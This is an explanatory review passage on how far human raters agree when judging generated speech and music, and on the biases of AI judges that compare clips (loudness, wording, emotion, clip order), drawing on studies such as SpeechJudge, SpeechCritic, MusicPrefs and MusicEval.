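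Software that predicts mean opinion scores adds another source of error. One common predictor, UTMOS, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with listeners' scores on clean audiobook speech, but −0.12 on speech from YouTube. UTMOS may be useful for speech like its training data, but its scores can't replace a listening test on other kinds of speech.

### How SpeechJudge collected 99,000 comparisons

SpeechJudge, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, had raters compare two voices instead of using mean opinion scores. Zhang and colleagues generated 99,000 pairs with six speech systems, in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. The 69 raters came from a professional annotation company in China and trained with a detailed manual. All raters of Chinese speech were native speakers. Those who judged English or mixed speech needed to have passed a Chinese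 university-level English exam or be equally proficient.

Two raters judged each pair independently on a five-step scale, from "A is much more natural" through "tie" to "B is much more natural". If they disagreed, a third rater also judged the pair. Pairs received 2.49 judgments on average, so about half needed a third rater.

When the researchers reduced the scale to A, tie or B, two raters agreed 50.7% of the time. Without ties, they agreed 69.0% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38 if A and B are equally common. Part of the increase comes from having two possible answers instead of three.

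| Speech | Two raters agree, ties included | Two raters agree, ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, regular | 55.5% | 74.4% |
| Chinese, expressive | 49.5% | 73.0% |
| English, regular | 54.9% | 61.7% |
| English, expressive | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Chinese and English mixed | 36.3% | 62.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on English to the raters, most of whom were native Mandarin speakers. They also suggest that the systems' English may have been better than their Chinese, which would make the differences between the English samples smaller. Having native English speakers judge the same pairs would show which explanation is right. Until then, the English labels are better evidence of what Chinese listeners who are proficient in English prefer than of what native speakers prefer.

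To make training labels, the researchers took a majority vote and dropped ties and pairs on which all three raters gave different answers. Raters also tended to prefer the more intelligible voice, even when asked about naturalness, so the researchers dropped pairs in which speech recognition software made far more errors on one recording than on the other. These steps left about 44,000 pairs, fewer than half the original number.

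### How AI judges compare with another listener

Zhang and colleagues tested AI judges on 1,000 of the remaining pairs, all with a unanimous winner. The best general AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the winner 69.1% of the time. The researchers see this as a large gap between AI and human judgment, but a new human listener wouldn't score 100% either.

The agreement figures give a rough estimate of how such a listener would do. If three people each choose A or B, and any two of them agree with probability P, then all three agree with probability (3P − 1) / 2. The chance that a third person sides with two who already agree is therefore:

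(3P − 1) / 2P

This is 83% for regular Chinese speech and 69% for regular English. The test has equal numbers of pairs from each of the five groups in the table above, and the average across them is 74%.

| Judge | Matches the unanimous label |
|---|---|
| UTMOS | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model trained on SpeechJudge | 72.7% |
| Another human rater (estimate) | about 74% |
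| Reward model that explains its choice first | 77.2% |
| The same model, majority of ten answers | 79.4% |

The estimate is uncertain because third raters judged only disputed pairs and the researchers removed pairs with large differences in intelligibility. It still suggests that Gemini was only slightly worse than a typical rater and the best reward model was slightly better. As with PickScore, this doesn't mean the model detects more than people do.

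### Unanimous and split votes in SpeechCritic

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to film dubbing. Raters heard an English sentence and two versions of it in Japanese or Spanish, then chose the better version overall, with no option to declare a tie. Both versions had the same wording, and raters were told to ignore translation quality. Most comparisons had three raters, so those votes were either unanimous or split 2–1.

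The published counts are enough to calculate agreement. Three raters form three pairs of raters. In a unanimous vote all three pairs agree, while in a 2–1 split only one does. The English–Spanish test set has 136 unanimous comparisons and 156 split ones:

agreement = (136 + 156/3) / 292 = 64.4%

With two answers in random order, chance agreement is about 50%:

κ = (0.644 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.29

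| | English–Spanish | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 136 | 160 |
| Split 2–1 | 156 | 116 |
| Unanimous if everyone guessed | 73 | 69 |
| Two raters agree | 64% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Huo and colleagues report a higher figure for Japanese, where a single rater matches the majority 85.8% of the time. But the majority includes that rater's own vote, so even three people guessing at random would each match it 75% of the time.

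The Spanish counts fit two very different explanations. In the first, every pair has a better version and each rater picks it 77% of the time, so the majority is right in about 86% of pairs. In the second, 84 pairs have a better version that every rater picks, and raters guess on the other 208. Guessing would make 52 of those 208 unanimous and split the other 156, for a total of 136 unanimous and 156 split pairs, exactly as observed. About 71% of the labels would then be random, and adding raters would only confirm that neither version was better in the 208 pairs.

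Huo and colleagues' AI judges provide some evidence that many split votes were close to guesses. The best judge matched the majority in 86% of the unanimous Japanese pairs but only 57% of the split ones. Several other versions matched it in 50% to 52% of the split pairs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the AI judges may have missed differences that people could hear.

Larger panels can distinguish between the two explanations. A panel of 20 would typically split about 15 to 5 if each rater is right 77% of the time, and about 10 to 10 if they are guessing. Huo and colleagues had all 20 of their Japanese listeners judge the same 30 comparisons, and the distribution of those votes would show how common real ties are.

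### A correlation of 0.53 and alphas above 0.9

Shen and colleagues, mainly at Meta, report a correlation of 0.53 between raters who scored how human a conversation sounded. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas of 0.87 to 0.97 for the naturalness of translated podcasts. These are different statistics, and converting them to the same measure widens the gap between them.

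Shen and colleagues split each recording's raters into two random groups, averaged the scores in each group, and correlated the averages. Each recording had 6.8 raters on average, so each group had about three or four people. Averaging removes much of the individual error, so single raters agree less than this correlation suggests. Alpha instead measures agreement between single scores. The correlation between two individual raters is about 0.25, estimated with a standard formula for the effect of averaging.

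The range of quality explains part of the remaining difference. For scores on a numerical scale, alpha is roughly:

alpha ≈ spread² / (spread² + error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the recordings' true quality, and the error is how far a single rater's score typically falls from a recording's true quality. Shen and colleagues' main dataset came from one speech system, so the recordings were probably similar in quality. They report an average squared difference of 0.301 between the two groups' scores, which, together with the correlation, implies a spread of about 0.41 points and an error of about 0.72.

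Koudounas and colleagues' raters heard four translation systems and a human recording. For podcasts translated into English, the five average scores for overall quality ran from 2.33 to 4.89, with a standard deviation of 0.91. If the naturalness scores had a similar spread, and the raters made errors as large as Shen and colleagues' raters did, alpha would be:

0.91² / (0.91² + 0.72²) ≈ 0.62

A wider range of quality can therefore raise alpha from 0.25 to about 0.6 without any improvement in the raters, but it can't explain an alpha above 0.9. Even if half the recordings deserved a 1 and the other half a 5, which is the largest spread possible on this scale, an error of 0.72 would give an alpha of only 0.89.

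For overall quality, alpha was 1.00 for all four languages translated into English, so the podcast raters must have given nearly identical scores. Each language had only six clips per direction, each in five versions, so raters may have learned to recognise the systems' voices and scored them the same way each time. If so, the results would be repeatable for those five voices but wouldn't show that listeners can agree so closely on new ones.

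Agreement was lower in the study's other two settings, where raters scored whether the voice was natural and clean. Alpha was 0.80 for dubbed television dialogue and 0.82 for medical conversations.

The correlation of 0.53 also understates how well an AI judge could do, although Shen and colleagues suggest it is the upper limit. It is the correlation between two small groups of raters, whereas they compare their model with the average of all raters, which contains less error. The full panel's reliability is about 2 × 0.53 / (1 + 0.53), or 0.70, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.83, the square root of that figure. Their model reached 0.40 on new recordings from the same system and 0.47 on recordings from a different one, so it is further from the best possible result than a comparison with 0.53 suggests.

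### What one overall choice conceals

After choosing the better version, Huo and colleagues' raters answered five separate questions, this time with ties allowed. The table shows how often the majority called the two Japanese versions a tie.

| Question | Majority chose "tie" |
|---|---|
| Emotion matches the English speaker | 25% |
| Timing and rhythm match | 40% |
| Voice resembles the English speaker | 52% |
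| Pronunciation and accent | 70% |
| Noise, glitches and other artifacts | 88% |

The overall winner therefore usually didn't win on every attribute. Most winners had no audible advantage in artifacts or pronunciation, and a reward model trained only on the overall choice can't learn from any single label which attributes the winner was better on. The percentages depend partly on the design of the pairs, because Huo and colleagues made only some of them to differ in accent or in similarity to the original voice.

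The separate answers also show that an AI judge reports differences that people don't. Across the five questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "tie" only 20% of the time, compared with 55% for the raters. On emotion, it did so in 3% of comparisons. This problem doesn't show up in its overall choice, because that question doesn't allow ties.

Huo and colleagues tested whether the five answers explain the overall choice by adding up the votes for each version, giving each question equal weight. The total predicted the overall winner in 93% of the Japanese development comparisons and 83% of the Spanish ones. But raters had chosen an overall winner first, so they may have adjusted their later answers to fit it. Reversing the order for half the raters would show how much this matters.

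A speech system can also do well on one quality and badly on another. In Minixhofer and colleagues' tests, TorToiSe scored 3.22 for naturalness but only 2.73 for resembling the speaker it was meant to copy, while GPTSoVITS scored 2.81 for naturalness and 3.82 for resemblance. TorToiSe would be the better choice for an anonymous narrator and GPTSoVITS for an actor's dubbed voice, but a single overall ranking couldn't show this.

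Raters sometimes agree less on separate questions than on overall quality. In the dubbing part of Koudounas and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.85 for overall quality but 0.72 for timing and 0.68 for lip movements. Narrow questions improved agreement on images when raters could check a definite fact, such as whether an object was present. It is harder to check whether a pause is slightly too long, and raters may need to replay the clip to notice it.

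Separate answers about accent and emotion are most useful when the overall vote is split. If all three raters say that voice A has the better accent and voice B the better emotion, but disagree on the winner, they heard the same differences and weighed them differently. If they disagree about the accent, at least one of them may have misheard. The overall vote is 2–1 in both cases, but clearer instructions about which quality matters more would help only in the first.

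## Loudness, wording and emotion in speech comparisons

When two speech clips differ only in volume, both people and AI judges tend to prefer the louder one. Longer, more detailed wording affects the AI judges much more than it affects people, while a sad tone of voice affects people more. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report these results in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a separate study from their *SpeechCritic*, in which they changed one property of speech at a time and gave the same kinds of pairs to 15 listeners and to AI judges.

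### One change at a time

The researchers tested six judges: two reward models from *SpeechJudge*, two other models specialised in speech quality (UniSRM and SQ-LLM), and two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the *SpeechJudge* models can only score single clips, so the other five judges compared the pairs, each in both orders.

For the loudness test, four speech systems generated 80 sentences. The researchers set all the clips to the same level, then multiplied each waveform by a constant to make it 3 or 6 decibels (dB) louder or quieter. Adding 6 dB roughly doubles the size of the sound wave and changes nothing else.

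For the wording test, the researchers used 149 Wikipedia sentences and a simplified version of each. The same system spoke both versions in the same voice. One simplified sentence is "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide", while the original specifies that the name Perth has been used. The original sentences take longer to say, so the researchers controlled for length in two ways. In one control, they added silence to the simplified clip until it was as long as the original. In the other, they repeated the simplified sentence.

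The emotion test used recordings of ten people who had each read the same 20 sentences in a neutral, happy, sad and angry voice. The researchers set the recordings to the same loudness and trimmed the silence at both ends. The two recordings in a pair have the same speaker and words, but pitch, pace and pauses all change together, so the test can't show which of them matters.

The listeners were native or near-native speakers of English. They were asked to "choose which utterance has better overall naturalness and speech quality", and they could declare a tie. Each judged 30 pairs, which gave 449 valid answers on 60 different pairs. They did not hear the silence and repetition controls or the angry recordings.

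### People and AI judges side by side

The table shows how often people and judges preferred the altered clip, with each tie counted as half a win. A value of 0.5 means no preference overall. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval for people, and the lowest and highest values among the five judges for judges.

| Altered clip, compared with the original | Pairs people heard | People | AI judges |
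|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | 12 | 0.612 (0.548 to 0.671) | 0.578 (0.541 to 0.616) |
| Richer wording | 18 | 0.547 (0.464 to 0.627) | 0.707 (0.570 to 0.846) |
| Sad instead of neutral | 15 | 0.217 (0.129 to 0.320) | 0.403 (0.328 to 0.555) |
| Happy instead of neutral | 15 | 0.407 (0.326 to 0.488) | 0.531 (0.470 to 0.598) |

Loudness affects the preferences of both people and the judges, but the difference is too small to tell which group it affects more. Richer wording mainly affects the judges. All five significantly preferred it, while the result for people could easily be due to chance. Both groups like speech less when the voice is sad, and this effect is much larger in people. The judges lean weakly towards happy voices, while people lean weakly against them. Three judges significantly preferred the happy voice and two had no clear preference. The interval for people just excludes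 0.5, but a separate significance test found no reliable effect.

These comparisons are rough because the judges' figures come from the full sets of 80 to 200 pairs, while people heard only 12 to 18 pairs of each kind. Huo and colleagues' intervals, like those in *WorldJen*, also don't account for the choice of listeners, so they are probably too narrow.

An average near 0.5 can mean either that most people heard no difference in quality or that they disagreed about which clip was better. The study doesn't report how many ties there were for each kind of pair, but the published averages and variances are enough to estimate this.

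| | Chose the altered clip | Tie | Chose the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | 30% | 62% | 8% |
| Richer wording | 34% | 42% | 24% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 14% | 15% | 71% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 29% | 24% | 47% |

Together these estimates imply that 34% of all answers were ties, which matches the rate the researchers report.

The researchers measured agreement with entropy instead of kappa or alpha. Entropy is 0 if all listeners give the same answer about a pair and 1.58 if they split evenly between the three possible answers. Each pair had only seven or eight answers, so even random answers would average about 1.4. The measured entropy was 0.76 for sad voices, 1.01 for loudness, 1.26 for wording and 1.31 for happy voices. Listeners mostly agreed that the sad clips were worse, but their answers about happy clips varied almost as much as random answers would. They report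 no repeated judgments, so it is unclear whether people have different tastes in happy voices or answered inconsistently.

### Is it a mistake to prefer the louder clip?

Huo and colleagues argue that loudness is not valid evidence of better speech, because the voice and the words are identical. Most listeners seem to have agreed. A 6 dB difference is easy to hear, so those who answered "tie" had probably noticed it and decided it didn't affect quality. But listeners who chose a clip picked the louder one almost four times as often as the quieter one.

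Listeners may have had a good reason to prefer the louder clips. The question included no instruction to ignore loudness, and the original clips were quiet, 7 dB below the level that the researchers chose for the emotion recordings. Even the louder clips were 1 dB below that level. Some listeners may therefore have preferred a normal volume to a low one, especially if they were in a noisy room.

Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In *Loudness Normalisation* (2014), Ronan, Sazdov and Ward review a study by Benjamin, who asked people at home which volumes matched their preferred level. An increase of about 3 dB made the sound noticeably louder, and about 6 dB made it too loud. If the quiet clips had already been at a comfortable level, many listeners should have disliked the louder ones.

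Telephone engineers treat volume as part of speech quality. In *Influence of Loudness Level on the Overall Quality of Transmitted Speech*, Côté, Gautier-Turbin and Möller (2007) varied the level of speech samples and also damaged them with compression and lost data. Loudness affected the overall ratings, and the size of the effect depended on the other damage and especially on the range of frequencies transmitted. PESQ, a standard automatic measure, couldn't predict the ratings of samples whose only fault was their level, because it first sets all speech to the same level. PESQ's developers had also kept the level constant in their tests. *A problem about the relationship between perceived quality and loudness* (Beerends, 2008) reports that work on PESQ's successor varied the level from 20 dB below normal to 6 dB above.

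Whether a preference for louder speech is an error therefore depends on what the judgment is for. Someone who rates a phone call as poor because it is too quiet is reporting a real problem. But a developer comparing how natural two speech systems sound learns nothing from a difference in volume, which is easy to change. A system trained on such judgments could raise its score just by speaking louder.

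Repeating the test at several playback volumes would help explain why listeners prefer the louder clip. If the preference disappears once the quieter clip is comfortably audible, listeners were probably choosing the clip that was easier to hear. If it remains, loudness itself is making the voice seem better.

### Richer wording and longer clips

The controls indicate that the judges don't simply prefer longer clips. On average, they scored the simplified clip with added silence at 0.41 against the plain one, and the repeated sentence at 0.46. The original wording scored 0.71 against the simplified clip and 0.70 when silence was added to that clip.

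The judges behind these averages differed widely. UniSRM's preference for the added silence was only 0.08, while the other four judges averaged 0.49. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the original wording fell from 0.66 to 0.54 when the simplified clip was equally long, so length may explain part of that preference. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length lowered its preference only from 0.701 to 0.695.

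Simplified sentences can also be awkward. Saying that Perth "is used" for other settlements is odd, and a listener who finds the sentence unnatural isn't necessarily misjudging the voice. The question was about the utterance, which could include its words. Longer sentences also give a voice more opportunity to vary its intonation. The judges therefore respond to the wording or to how the system speaks it, but the test doesn't separate the two.

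People may share a weaker form of this preference. Their interval extends to 0.627 and includes the *SpeechJudge* model's 0.570. There is therefore strong evidence that UniSRM and SQ-LLM give wording too much weight, but not that *SpeechJudge* does.

### Sad voices and missing context

People's much lower score for sad voices doesn't necessarily mean that the judges are less sensitive to sadness, because several judges often chose a clip for its position in the pair. UniSRM's preference for the emotional clip changed by about 0.80 on average when the clips swapped places, so its average over both orders has to lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, whatever effect the emotion has on its choices.

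The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for the *SpeechJudge* model. If position affected judgments of sad voices about as strongly as those of other emotions, none of these judges could have scored as low as people did, at 0.217. SQ-LLM, whose answers depended least on position, had the strongest preference against sad voices of any judge, at 0.328. Averaging the two orders stops position from favouring either clip, but it also makes a judge's other preferences look weaker.

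Preferring the neutral voice may be reasonable when a sentence has no context. In one pair, a speaker says "One two three, where is your breakfast" in a neutral voice and then in a sad one. The *SpeechJudge* model gave the neutral version 9 out of 10 and the sad version 2, describing the sad one as flat, slow and robotic, with unnatural pauses. The model detected real features of sad speech but treated them as faults.

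Some listeners may have reasoned the same way, particularly because the instructions said that the clips could be synthetic. Others may have thought that a question about breakfast doesn't call for sadness. Both groups would choose the neutral clip, and the study didn't ask them why. In an audiobook's funeral scene, though, a neutral voice would sound less natural. The high agreement on sad voices is good evidence of what people prefer for isolated sentences, but it doesn't show that they would want a neutral voice when the scene is sad.

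### Matching loudness before a listening test

Listening-test standards require organisers to match the loudness of clips so that they can tell what caused a difference in ratings. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), which defines the MUSHRA method, says that a test should reveal the effects of the factors under study and only those. If system A's clips are both clearer and louder than system B's, organisers can't tell from the ratings how much of A's lead comes from clarity.

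Under this standard, a group of skilled listeners adjusts the excerpts by ear until they agree on the relative levels. Raters may then change the overall volume by up to 4 dB during a session to suit their preference, but nobody may adjust levels within an item, since that could make one version louder than another. The ITU notes in its recommendation for small impairments that it is unknown whether a listener's chosen volume affects which faults they can hear, so organisers should report any changes.

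Developers with thousands of clips can match them with software. The standard algorithm, which ITU (2023) specifies for broadcasting, first filters the sound so that high frequencies count more and very low ones less, roughly as they do for human hearing. It then squares the signal and averages it over blocks of 400 milliseconds, leaving out silent and very quiet blocks. For a single channel, the result is:

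loudness = −0.691 + 10 × log₁₀(average power of the filtered signal)

Loudness is measured in LUFS, loudness units relative to full scale, where full scale is the highest level a digital file can hold. Doubling the size of the wave quadruples its power and adds about 6 units, because 10 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 6. If one voice measures −20 LUFS and another −26, turning the first down by 6 dB makes them equally loud on this scale. Huo and colleagues set their clips to −30 LUFS for the loudness test and −23 LUFS for the emotion test.

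The algorithm only estimates how loud something sounds. An earlier version of ITU's recommendation warns that the result is uncertain and depends on the listener, the material and the listening conditions. A deep voice and a thin, sharp one may have the same measured loudness but sound unequally loud, so checking a sample by ear is worthwhile.

Ronan and colleagues cite two sources that indicate how closely loudness needs to be matched. In an experiment by Norcross and others, listeners could, on average, detect a difference of 0.5 dB within the same material and 1.24 dB between different material. Katz, a mastering engineer, reported that expert listeners heard more space and depth in the louder version at a difference of only 0.2 dB, but his report is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

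Listeners can also hear a difference in loudness without preferring the louder clip. The five AI judges averaged only 0.51 for clips that were 3 dB louder, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a significant preference. The study tested people only on the 6 dB difference, so it doesn't show how small a difference would still affect their choices. Software can easily match clips to within half a decibel, which avoids the question.

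Loudness seems to matter less when people rate one item at a time. Inglis (2011), in *Is Loud Music Better?*, submitted three songs to an online review service at their original level, 3 dB quieter and 6 dB quieter. At least 80 people rated each version, which they heard among unrelated songs. The overall ratings of the three versions differed by no more than the service's normal variation of 5%. The quietest version of the electronic track scored 13% higher for market potential than the loudest, but the jazz and pop tracks scored higher for "passion" at their original level.

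This evidence is limited because it covers only three songs and the reviewers' volume settings weren't controlled, but the AI judges showed a similar pattern. SQ-LLM gave the original and the 6 dB louder clips the same scores when it rated them separately, but its preference for the louder ones was 0.591 when it compared them directly. Matching loudness would therefore help pairwise tests most.

Judges' written explanations are no substitute for matching loudness. In the loudness test, UniSRM's choices changed with the loudness level, but its explanations referred to naturalness, prosody and quality and never used words such as "loud", "quiet" or "volume".

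### Which cues can be equalised

Organisers can safely trim silence before and after the speech. When Huo and colleagues added one second of silence to both ends of a clip, UniSRM's preference for it fell to 0.07. Pauses within the speech should stay, because they are part of how a system speaks.

A test of voices can easily control for wording by having both systems read the same script. Voice assistants compose their own answers, though, and making them read a script would remove part of what users care about. Raters therefore need separate questions about the answer and the voice.

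Length is harder to match, because one system may read the same sentence more slowly than another. Speeding up the slower clip would change its pace, and adding silence to the faster one would introduce a new cue. It is better to leave both as they are and let raters judge the pace.

Emotion can't be removed from speech without changing the performance. Organisers can tell raters which emotion the speaker intended, or compare only clips meant to express the same emotion. Raters can then judge whether a sad voice sounds convincingly sad, rather than whether sadness is better than neutrality.

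Loudness is sometimes part of the performance. Turning a whole clip up or down keeps the contrast between stressed and unstressed words, but it can make a whisper as loud as a shout. If a script calls for a whisper, raters should also hear the clips at their original levels and say whether the volume suits the scene.

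## Generated music: taste, expertise and what is seen

Music experts agree almost perfectly on how to rank music generators, but much less on which pieces by the same generator are best. Some of that disagreement must come from differences in taste and some from error. The main studies of generated music can't separate the two, because no listener heard the same pair twice. What listeners see can also change how they judge what they hear.

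### Disagreement as noise and as a finding

Some researchers treat disagreement about music as noise. On this view, each piece has a certain level of quality that raters perceive imperfectly, so researchers should train raters, exclude those who deviate, and average the remaining ratings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, describe personal preference as a problem because it hides whatever patterns make music good.

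In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) argue that low agreement among listeners may mean they like different things, and that it doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison between systems. They advise researchers to report how much listeners differ as a separate result, and to list experts and lay listeners separately.

Each view suits some questions. If a recording crackles, a listener who says it is clean has missed a flaw. But a listener who prefers a slow piano piece to a dance track hasn't made a mistake, and averaging out that preference loses information about the audience.

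People can also use the second view to excuse bad data, because listeners who click at random disagree too. Modrzejewski and colleagues want each listener to judge several pieces and each piece to have several listeners. Researchers can then tell which listeners are generous and which pieces are popular. But to tell whether an unusual vote was taste or a slip, they would need the same listener to judge the piece again, as one rater in *WorldJen* did with video.

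Differences between groups of listeners would also be a sign of taste. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), people aged 34 to 41 preferred the AI-generated music 78.7% of the time, compared with 35% to 67% in other age groups. This is weak evidence, because only one age group stands out and the researchers tested several other characteristics.

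### Fidelity and musicality in MusicPrefs

Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, limited one source of disagreement by asking two questions instead of one. For their dataset, MusicPrefs, crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of instrumental clips from seven generators. They chose the clip with better fidelity (the quality of the sound) and the clip with better musicality (the music itself), and could declare a tie on either question. They didn't see the prompts, so they couldn't mark a clip down for not matching its prompt.

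The answers on fidelity and musicality were the same in only 61% of pairs. With a single question about quality, each worker would have had to decide which of the two mattered more. The table shows the generators' Bradley–Terry scores, which Huang and colleagues calculated after discarding ties (25% of answers on fidelity and 19% on musicality).

| Generator | Fidelity | Musicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
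| MusicGen Large | 23.0 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| MusicGen Medium | 17.4 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| MusicGen Small | 14.7 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| MusicLDM | 10.5 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Stable Audio Open | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Riffusion | 10.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

Each column adds up to about 100, which suggests that a generator's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of their two scores. Stable Audio Open would then beat MusicLDM in 57% of decided votes on fidelity but only 40% on musicality. MusicLDM ranks higher overall because Huang and colleagues gave the two questions roughly equal weight. Someone who cares more about clean sound could reasonably reverse the order. MusicGen Large leads on both questions, so its first place doesn't depend on the weights.

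To measure agreement, two more workers judged 126 of the pairs. The three workers reached a majority on 88% of these pairs for musicality and 76% for fidelity. It is unclear whether the researchers counted two votes for "tie" as a majority. If they did, three people guessing would reach a majority on about 81% of pairs for musicality and 79% for fidelity, so the fidelity result would be no sign of agreement. If they counted only majorities for one of the clips, guessing would produce 72% and 63%, and both results would be better than chance.

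### Learned aesthetic scores against listeners' choices

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Audiobox Aesthetics, a set of four automatic scores from Meta, could predict the choices in MusicPrefs. Meta had trained the scores on ratings of 97,000 audio samples, about a third of them music. The 158 raters had passed a qualification test that compared their answers with a reference set.

For each of 2,515 pairs of clips, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the worker had chosen the clip with the higher score. Excluding ties, the "content usefulness" score matched workers' musicality choices most often, in 62.3% of pairs, and "production quality" matched their fidelity choices most often, in 59.1%. "Production complexity" matched fidelity choices in only 43.2% of pairs, so workers tended to choose the simpler clip as the better-sounding one.

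The researchers call this very poor agreement, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores can't replace the workers' choices on these pairs, but the result doesn't show that the scores are bad, because nearly every pair has only one vote. As with the image reward models, even a perfect predictor of the popular choice would match single votes only as often as workers side with most listeners. A 62.3% match is close to the best possible result if workers do so 65% of the time, but poor if they do so 85% of the time. The agreement figures for MusicPrefs are too ambiguous to show which rate is closer to the truth.

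The test also doesn't show that the two groups of people disagreed about music, because they answered different questions and no one from Meta's group heard the MusicPrefs clips. A neural network scored the clips instead, and it makes errors. On a scale from 1 to 10, it gave clips from the generator JASCO an average of 7.33 for enjoyment and recordings made by people only 6.21, or 6.25 without those labelled "low quality". Listeners might agree with the network, but the comparison uses only its scores.

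### A ranking from 7,800 single votes

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of twelve generators and MTG-Jamendo, a collection of human-made tracks. Each source supplied one clip for each of 100 sets of three descriptive tags. The thirteen sources form 78 pairs, so the 100 sets gave 7,800 questions about which clip people preferred and another 7,800 about which fitted the tags better.

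More than 2,500 people answered three questions of each kind. All were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used music streaming services, so the results are little evidence about older listeners. Participants couldn't declare a tie. At three preference questions each, 2,600 people would answer each question exactly once, so each question seems to have been judged only once, and agreement can't be calculated between listeners or between one listener's repeated answers.

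All clips were ten seconds long and instrumental. The researchers cut longer tracks, including those by human musicians and the commercial generators Suno and Udio, to the ten seconds with the most energy, to avoid silence. This gave those tracks an advantage over the output of generators that made only short clips. The researchers don't mention matching loudness, so the selected passages may also have benefited from being louder.

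Suno v3.5 ranked first, and Suno and Udio both ranked above the human-made tracks. The Bradley–Terry scores imply that Suno v3.5 would win 56% of votes against Suno v3 and 93% against AudioLDM 2 Large, the lowest-ranked generator.

Elo ratings depend on the order in which votes are processed. To test stability, Grötschla and colleagues calculated the ratings for 10,000 random orders of the votes and averaged them, which removes this effect. But they used the same votes each time, so the procedure doesn't show how much the ranking would change with other listeners or tags.

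Each source appeared in 1,200 preference questions, so as a rough estimate, a gap of less than about 0.17 between two Bradley–Terry scores could be chance. Suno v3.5's lead over Suno v3 (0.23) is probably real. The order of Stable Audio 1, Riffusion and the two smaller versions of MusicGen isn't established, because their scores are all within 0.13 of each other.

A ranking that is stable in one study may also not hold in another. MusicGen Medium would win 63% of votes against Riffusion according to MusicPrefs, but only 50% according to Grötschla and colleagues. Their listeners also preferred Riffusion to AudioLDM 2 about two-thirds of the time, while the two models were nearly equal in MusicPrefs. The studies used different prompts and questions, so both groups of listeners could be right.

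### Agreement among experts

The best figures on expert agreement come from *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a test of AI judges. It used the MusicEval dataset, in which 14 music experts rated 2,748 clips from 31 generators. Five experts rated each clip's overall musical impression from 1 to 5. The table shows how well one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other experts' ratings.

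| What the ratings compare | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Generators' average scores | 0.98 |
| All clips | 0.61 |
| Clips from the same generator | 0.25 |

Averaging makes the agreement look higher, as it did with the speech ratings. The correlations between two individual experts would be about 0.47 for all clips and 0.15 for clips from the same generator. The experts can therefore tell good generators from bad ones, but one expert's opinion of a particular clip is a poor guide to another's. This is partly because clips from the same generator differ less in quality, as with images and speech.

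The single-expert figures are also a baseline for the five AI judges. The best, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.31 with the experts over all clips, about half that of a single expert. For clips from the same generator, its correlation was 0.30, slightly higher than a single expert's. The other judges were weaker, and their results changed easily with how they were tested. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski played pairs of clips in both orders, Music Flamingo chose the second clip in 99% of pairs, whichever clip it was. Rewording the question moved its correlation with the experts between 0.00 and 0.25.

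It is still unclear whether trained musicians agree more than other listeners, because MusicEval had no untrained group. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), untrained listeners had alphas of only 0.10 to 0.19, but they were rating how sweet, salty, bitter or sour the music seemed, a much stranger question than how good it is. Training doesn't guarantee agreement. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which teachers disagreed widely about piano performances despite strict grading guidelines. The psychologist Tsay, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, puts average agreement among expert judges at 67%.

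To test directly whether musicians hear generated music more reliably than other listeners do, researchers could play both groups the same clips and repeat some of them. If musicians agreed more with each other and with their own earlier answers, they would probably be hearing more reliably. If they agreed more only with each other, they might just have learned to like the same things.

### From ten seconds to a whole song

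Listeners can hear poor sound or a clumsy rhythm in a short excerpt, but they can't tell whether a chorus returns or how the whole song develops. Modrzejewski and colleagues say there is no accepted procedure for judging full songs and no standard measure of their long-range structure. They ask researchers to state whether their excerpts come from longer pieces.

The closest test on generated music used AI judges instead of people. The judges' ratings of 12-second excerpts correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 with their ratings of the full clips. But the full clips lasted at most 30 seconds, and these judges agreed only weakly with experts. They may have been responding to features present throughout a clip, such as its genre or sound quality.

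Music competitions provide some evidence about human judgment, because a jury hears whole performances and researchers can ask other people to predict its verdict from a few seconds. In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) played listeners six-second recordings of a competition winner and a competitor who had usually gone out in an earlier round. Listeners picked the winner 68.4% of the time, but only 44.6% of the time when the other competitor was the runner-up, which is slightly worse than guessing. Listeners can therefore hear a large difference in quality in six seconds, but not the small differences that decide a final. A jury's verdict is also an imperfect standard, since it can depend on the order in which musicians play.

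### Competition winners in silent video

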